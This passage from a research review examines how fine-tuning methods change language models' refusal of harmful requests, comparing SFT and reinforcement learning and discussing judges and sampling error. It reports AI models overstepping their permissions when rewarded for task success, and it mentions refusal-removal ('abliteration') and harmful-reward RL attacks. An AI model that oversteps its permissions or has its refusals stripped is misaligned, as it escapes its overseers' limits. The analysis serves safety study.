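$$\big|\mathbb{E}^*[s]-\mathbb{E}[s]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(p^*\,\|\,p)}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{p^*}{p}-1\right)^2\right].$$

In the example with a 1% reward, the right-hand side is about 4.4. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the bound provides no guarantee. Multiplying the right-hand side by the standard deviation of $s$, here 0.218, gives a valid and tighter bound of 0.949, which equals the actual fall.

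The paper argues that independence holds if the reward is zero outside the target task. That would be true if training included harmful prompts, gave every answer to them zero reward and computed the KL penalty on them. The penalty would then keep the model close to the reference model on those prompts. But the actual training used mathematics or coding problems, where the covariance is zero only because practically any answer is safe. Neither the reward nor the penalty applies to harmful prompts, so the formula for the optimum does not describe the model's behaviour on them. Any change in that behaviour comes through the shared weights, as in SFT.

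### Results on five sets of harmful prompts

Cho and colleagues tested the models on five sets of harmful requests, using the HarmBench classifier as one of two judges. Two of the supervised models and one of the reinforcement-learning models started from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Test set | Prompts | Before | Reinforcement learning | SFT: OpenThinker | SFT: s1.1 |
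|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, varied harms | 1,000 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| CoNa, hate speech | 178 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| Physical safety | 100 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| Q-Harm, harmful questions | 100 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 33.0 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning damaged safety much less than either supervised run did. But its increase on BeaverTails, from 9.9% to 15.7%, is too large to be sampling noise, since the standard errors are about one point. The conclusion that reinforcement learning maintains safety comes from an average over six models, whose harm rate fell by 3.2 points, compared with an average rise of 24.8 points for the two supervised models.

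Weighting the five sets by their number of prompts closely reproduces the reported figures and shows that the fall in the average comes entirely from two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Harm rates fell by 8.8 and 20.4 points in those two models, while they rose by between 0.6 and 4.0 points in each of the other four. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts before training, so it had few refusals to lose.

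The comparison with SFT also changes the objective, the prompts and the source of the answers all at once. OpenThinker and s1.1 are released models that other groups trained on their own sets of reasoning examples, while the reinforcement-learning model was trained on ordinary mathematics problems. Harm rates rose by 15 and 34 points in the two supervised models, even though both were trained with the same kind of loss.

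OpenThinker and s1.1 also improved much more than the reinforcement-learning model. On the 2024 AIME competition, the starting model scored 13.3%, the reinforcement-learning model 16.7%, OpenThinker 60.0% and s1.1 53.3%. The reinforcement-learning model's gain of 3.4 points is about one extra problem out of 30. A model that has barely changed would probably keep most of its refusals under any objective. A fair test would compare the methods on the same prompts and at equal gains, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for general abilities.

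### Rewards that conflict with safety

Independence can fail badly when unsafe behaviour helps with the task. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained models on tasks where overstepping their permissions could help them succeed. Under restricted permissions, the starting model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training on task reward alone reduced this to 25.0%, while training with an added penalty for violations raised it to 91.7%. Overstepping makes success more likely and safety less likely, so the covariance in the formula above is negative. The experiment measured compliance with permissions rather than refusal of harmful requests, but it shows that on-policy training with a perfectly checkable reward can quickly remove safe behaviour.

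*Bait* (2026) reports that several studies have found that attacks using reinforcement learning with deliberately harmful rewards destroy safety more effectively than SFT on harmful examples, and leave the model's abilities intact. On-policy training has little effect on other skills, which makes it attractive for ordinary tasks but also makes the resulting harmful model more capable.

Evidence about released reasoning models is less clear. In *MortalMATH* (2026), specialised reasoning models often kept solving an algebra problem while the user described a life-threatening emergency. The paper suggests training with verifiable rewards as a possible cause but acknowledges that its evidence is only correlational. In Latif and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3, the reinforcement-learning stage did not increase harmful answers.

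### The loss or the source of the answers

The likelihood loss does not cause forgetting by itself. In both "RL's Razor" and "Retaining by Doing", sampling answers from the current model and running SFT on the correct ones preserved older abilities. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly. SFT on answers resampled from the current model shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy, while the same loss on a fixed dataset substantially reduced performance. MaxRL, which approaches the log-likelihood of a correct outcome, is another likelihood objective that trains on the model's own samples. The comparison of six objectives by Vennemeyer and colleagues cannot address the role of sampling, because it did not include reinforcement learning on freshly sampled answers.

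The source of the answers affects the results more than the loss does, but neither fully determines them. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics in several ways. The scores are percentages.

| Training | School mathematics | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
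| SFT with a high learning rate and five passes | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| On-policy training with the damaged SFT model as teacher | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

Mild SFT learned more than reinforcement learning without forgetting more. In the fourth run, the student began each answer, the damaged model continued it, and the student trained on the continuation with ordinary cross-entropy. The student outperformed the damaged model on all three tests, which suggests that it matters where in an answer the training takes place. Both models had drifted almost equally far from the starting model by Nie's measure, so distance alone did not determine forgetting. However, these results come from a single small model, and the damaged run's aggressive settings may explain part of the difference.

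In one experiment with a robot model, on-policy sampling was not enough to preserve older skills. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, trained the model on one task and measured its success on older ones, which was 49% before training. It fell to 9% after SFT and to 39% after training with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a clip that limits how far each update can move the model. With the clip removed, PPO training reduced it to 3%. All three trained models succeeded at the new task at least 87% of the time. However, PPO usually reuses each batch of samples for several updates, so without the clip the data may have become noticeably off-policy.

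For general abilities, the best-supported explanation is that training on answers from a source other than the current model makes large, damaging updates more likely, and that using freshly sampled answers, small steps or clipping can each prevent many of these updates. The likelihood loss does no particular harm when the answers come from the current model.

The same conclusion is only an inference for refusals. The studies with matched prompts report safety as part of an average, and the study that reports it separately does not match the data. On-policy training may well prevent the damage from learning an unfamiliar style, but it still rewards answering benign prompts and includes nothing that favours refusing harmful ones. A direct test would train two copies of one aligned model on the same harmless prompts with the same likelihood loss, using the model's own fresh answers for one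 copy and another model's answers for the other. It would then compare their refusal rates at equal gains on the task.

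## Tests of released models and the reliability of safety scores

Developers who publish a fine-tuned model usually choose its settings by how well it performs the task, whereas many of the experiments above fixed their settings in advance. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) came closer to developers' usual practice in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They used LoRA to train four aligned models on tasks with checkable answers: school mathematics (GSM8K), science reasoning, multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). They tried four LoRA configurations over five passes through the data and kept the most accurate checkpoint for each task.

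The table gives the percentage of 1,840 harmful prompts that each model answered harmfully, according to the judge model Llama Guard 3.

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

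The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five, but nine of the changes were smaller than two points. A judging error described below probably explains much of the two largest increases, which occurred in the Qwen models after training on ARC. Qwen3 4B, which was much less safe than the others at the start, became far safer after training on the other three tasks. Choosing settings for accuracy therefore doesn't reliably reduce safety, at least in small models trained with LoRA.

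### Audits of published models

These were laboratory models with known data and settings. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit to include models in actual use. It tested 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal fine-tunes, controlled adaptations, and the models they were fine-tuned from. Changes in safety were often large but inconsistent, and models frequently improved on one benchmark while getting worse on another. The number of models that "lost safety" would therefore depend on the benchmark used.

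In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) report results for each model separately. They began with about 2,700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, all derived from four small base models. They filtered these by keyword, had a language model rate each remaining model's documentation, and picked a varied set by hand from the best documented. The table covers the 11 fine-tunes they compared with an aligned parent. A negative safety change means the model became less safe, and the last column shows how much more often it refused harmless prompts, both in percentage points.

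| Parent | Fine-tuned model | Safety | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | code-instruct | −3.1 | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abliterated | −1.9 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | APIGen-FC | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +0.5 |
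| Qwen3-1.7B | Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | hh_harmful | −2.7 | +18.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DynaGuard | +0.5 | +23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +29.7 |

Eight of the 11 models scored lower than their parents. But the safety score averages five benchmarks with about 1,700 test prompts in all, so sampling error alone could produce changes of up to about four points. By that standard, three models clearly lost safety, two clearly gained it, and the results for the other six are uncertain. The reported average fall for the Llama models, 4.9 points, includes the pretrained Llama, which never had the parent's safety training. Without the pretrained model, the average fall is 3.1 points.

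Two of the models seem to have been made unsafe on purpose. "Abliterated" in one model's name refers to a technique for removing refusals, and the other's name, hh_harmful, suggests that it was trained on harmful data. Yet they lost only two or three points, much less than the programming model Sushi-Coder. Either their parent models already complied with many of these requests or the score is not very sensitive to missing refusals. The gain in Qwen3-1.7B-FC is also hard to interpret, because the model refused far more harmless prompts too and may have become less willing, or less able, to answer anything.

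Han and Takahashi also compared each model's internal refusal direction with its parent's. The similarity was only weakly related to the overall loss across safety, cyber misuse, false refusals and general ability. Sushi-Coder's direction was almost the same as its parent's.

This kind of audit can't determine why a model changed, because developers rarely publish the full training data, the learning rate or the number of passes, and the models in this sample come from a mixture of SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning and direct edits to the weights. The 11 models were also hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) retrieved 834,963 models from Hugging Face, and 49,982 of them had a valid configuration file for an adapter such as LoRA.

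### Medical and other specialised models

*JMedEthicBench* (2026) is one of several studies that compare medical models with the models they were fine-tuned from. It uses three-turn Japanese conversations designed to draw out unsafe medical answers. II-Medical-8B scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for Qwen3-8B, its parent model. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 4.85, compared with 6.40 for its parent. If the medical training was mostly in another language, some of the drop could be because the models became worse at Japanese.

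*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The result for MedGemma depended on its size. Overall, the paper found no significant safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical shows that specialisation need not erode safety, but it's unclear from this comparison which part of its training made the difference.

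An earlier test by the security vendor Cisco, *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*, found that fine-tuned variants were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreak instructions as the original model. This ratio is hard to compare with the point differences above.

Medical safety tests can also measure things other than refusal, such as demographic bias. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) changed the patient's demographic details in 40 cases and checked whether the model's judgement changed. Qwen3-8B gave biased judgements in 6 cases and a medically fine-tuned version in 13. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.11, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. The fine-tuned model did worse on every safety measure in the study, which is somewhat stronger evidence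 than this comparison alone.

### ASFT in production: Palmyra x6

Developers seldom state the objective used to train a published model, but the company Writer does for Palmyra x6. In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) report that they trained it from GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active for each token. They used synthetic examples of multi-step work with tools such as web search and code execution. Their objective was ASFT, the probability-weighted loss with a KL anchor. They set the penalty weight to K = 0.1 and used a frozen copy of GLM-5.2 as the reference.

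The report writes the anchor as KL(reference ‖ model), but the program doesn't sum over the vocabulary. It looks only at the token in the training example. With $p$ for the model's probability of that token and $r$ for the reference's, the penalty is

$$\frac{r}{p} - 1 - \log\frac{r}{p}.$$

If the tokens were samples from the model in training, the average of this quantity would be KL(model ‖ reference). On fixed training tokens it is generally neither divergence. Its derivative with respect to $\log p$ is $1 - r/p$, so the token weight for the whole objective is

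$$w = p - K\left(1 - \frac{r}{p}\right),$$

assuming that the program averages both terms over the same tokens.

At K = 0.1, the anchor blocks learning of tokens to which GLM-5.2 assigned very low probability and only slows learning of the rest. If the reference probability is above 0.025, $w$ is positive at every value of $p$, so training can push the token's probability all the way to 1, as in SFT. If the reference probability is 0.01, $w$ falls to zero when $p$ reaches about 0.011, and learning stops almost at once. The anchor does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens.

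Neither term involves a harmful prompt. In their discussion of safeguards, Du and colleagues say they expect the anchor to limit drift in refusals but have not rigorously tested this.

They did test the finished model on FORTRESS, a set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria. Higher scores are better in both columns.

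| Model | Safety on adversarial prompts | Helpfulness on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | 97.2 |
| Palmyra x6 | 55.4 | 97.4 |
| Palmyra x6 with Writer's system message | 67.0 | 96.4 |

The report emphasises the last row, but that score was obtained with a system message, which is not part of the weights and might have improved the parent's score too. Without the message, Palmyra x6 scored three points below its parent. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the margin of error is up to six points, so the result is consistent with a modest loss of safety or no loss. A separate evaluation of 19,674 responses focused on political bias, factual accuracy and refusals to answer sensitive questions.

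Even if the safety score hadn't changed at all, the anchor might not be the reason. Training used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and one pass over a small dataset, and a student model wrote its own solutions with a teacher's solutions as guidance. Any of these could have kept the model close to GLM-5.2. During development, Du and colleagues trained both plain SFT and ASFT models on an earlier base. Running FORTRESS on pairs of those checkpoints that differ only in the objective would test whether the anchor affects the score.

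### Random seeds, temperature and prompts

The same fine-tuning recipe can produce models with different safety scores. The random seed determines the order of the training examples and the initial adapter weights, and most studies use only one seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used five seeds in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and tested the checkpoints on the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench.

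In every case, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Every model answered the same 440 prompts, so the choice of prompts did not cause this spread. Training one model with each of two objectives could therefore produce a nine-point difference even if the objectives were equally safe.

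Some of the variation comes from decoding. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable token, and at higher temperatures it samples more freely. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same checkpoint five times at temperature 0.7, the scores differed between runs, generally by more after fine-tuning than before. One Llama checkpoint refused to write an insult about Asian students in one run and wrote it in another. For the Llama models, the average share of fulfilled requests was always higher at 0.7 than at 0, though the ranges across seeds overlapped. Temperature made no visible difference for the Mistral models.

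The text around a request also affects safety scores. Fraser and colleagues name system prompts and prompt templates (the fixed format in which a model receives a request) among the factors, but they did not vary them. For Palmyra x6, the system message alone raised the safety score by 11.6 points. A comparison that changes the template along with the weights can't separate their effects.

The same paper contains an experiment close to the direct test proposed in the previous section. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers with five seeds. It fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than after training on the original answers. After one pass over its own Dolly answers, it was safer than before training, but by the end of training it was slightly less safe.

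This is direct evidence that the source of the training answers affects refusals even when the likelihood loss stays the same. However, it comes from one small model. The comparison also doesn't hold gains from training equal, because a model that trains on its own answers has little new to learn. The starting point is uncertain too, since Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the pretrained versions, which would have had fewer refusals to lose.

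### Judges and benchmarks

Changing the judge can reverse a trend in safety scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same Alpaca-trained models with Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, and with SORRY-Bench's own judge, which measures compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can comply with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. For Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth pass through the training data, while compliance rose.

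This may explain why the two studies disagree. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard and found that safety usually worsened in the first one or two passes and then recovered. Fraser and colleagues used the compliance judge and found that safety stayed at the lower level or declined further. The studies also used different models and training settings, so the judge is only one possible cause.

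Judges are least reliable when fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability to write. After training on ARC, where every answer is a single letter, Qwen3 4B often responded to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, which helps explain the apparent rise from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a separate language model, to reveal such cases.

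SORRY-Bench's judge makes a related mistake. One Llama model, asked for insults to use at a family dinner, replied with a harmless remark about the economy. The judge counted the request as fulfilled, although a toxicity detector scored the reply's toxicity at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of harmful prompts can determine whether a model appears to have become less safe. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 prompts with clearly harmful intent. The same judge scored both tests.

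### The sampling error of an ASR

A test set is a sample of all the harmful requests that users might make. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts harmfully, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an attack success rate of 10% on 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.03, or about 6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. The margin is 2.8 points with 440 prompts and 1.4 points with 1,840.

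The difference between two models' rates carries the uncertainty of both. If both rates are near 10%, each measured on 100 prompts, the margin of error for the difference is about 8 points. The next table applies the same calculation to results from this section and earlier ones.

| Comparison | Prompts | Harmful or biased answers | Margin for the difference | Exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after Alpaca | 330 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 5.6 | Yes |
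| Gemma-3-1B, before and after harmless English data | 440 | 30.2% → 65.5% | 6.2 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B, before and after the same data | 440 | 34.5% → 38.4% | 6.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and OpenThinker | 100 | 10% → 33% | 10.9 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before and after reinforcement learning | 100 | 10% → 12% | 8.7 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, before and after medical SFT | 40 | 15% → 32.5% | 18.3 | No |

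Safety scores are easily reliable enough to show that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals, but they are too unreliable to support many of the finer comparisons between objectives and defences. These include the difference of at most 0.9 points between SFT and the constrained loss when both used a warm-up.

These margins are somewhat too wide when both models answer the same prompts, because a paired test can use the change on each prompt. Suppose the number of harmful answers out of 100 rises from 10 to 18. If the original 10 stay harmful and 8 new ones appear, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.008. If 5 become safe and 13 new ones appear, the total is still 18 but the p-value is 0.10. Readers can't tell these cases apart when researchers publish only the two percentages.

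Testing with more prompts reduces sampling error but not the variation between training seeds. For rates near 10%, about 1,700 prompts reduce the margin of error for a difference between two rates to two percentage points. A company deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint can ignore the variation between seeds, but it needs enough prompts, a suitable judge and the system message its users will get. A researcher who wants to know whether an objective preserves refusals also needs several training runs.
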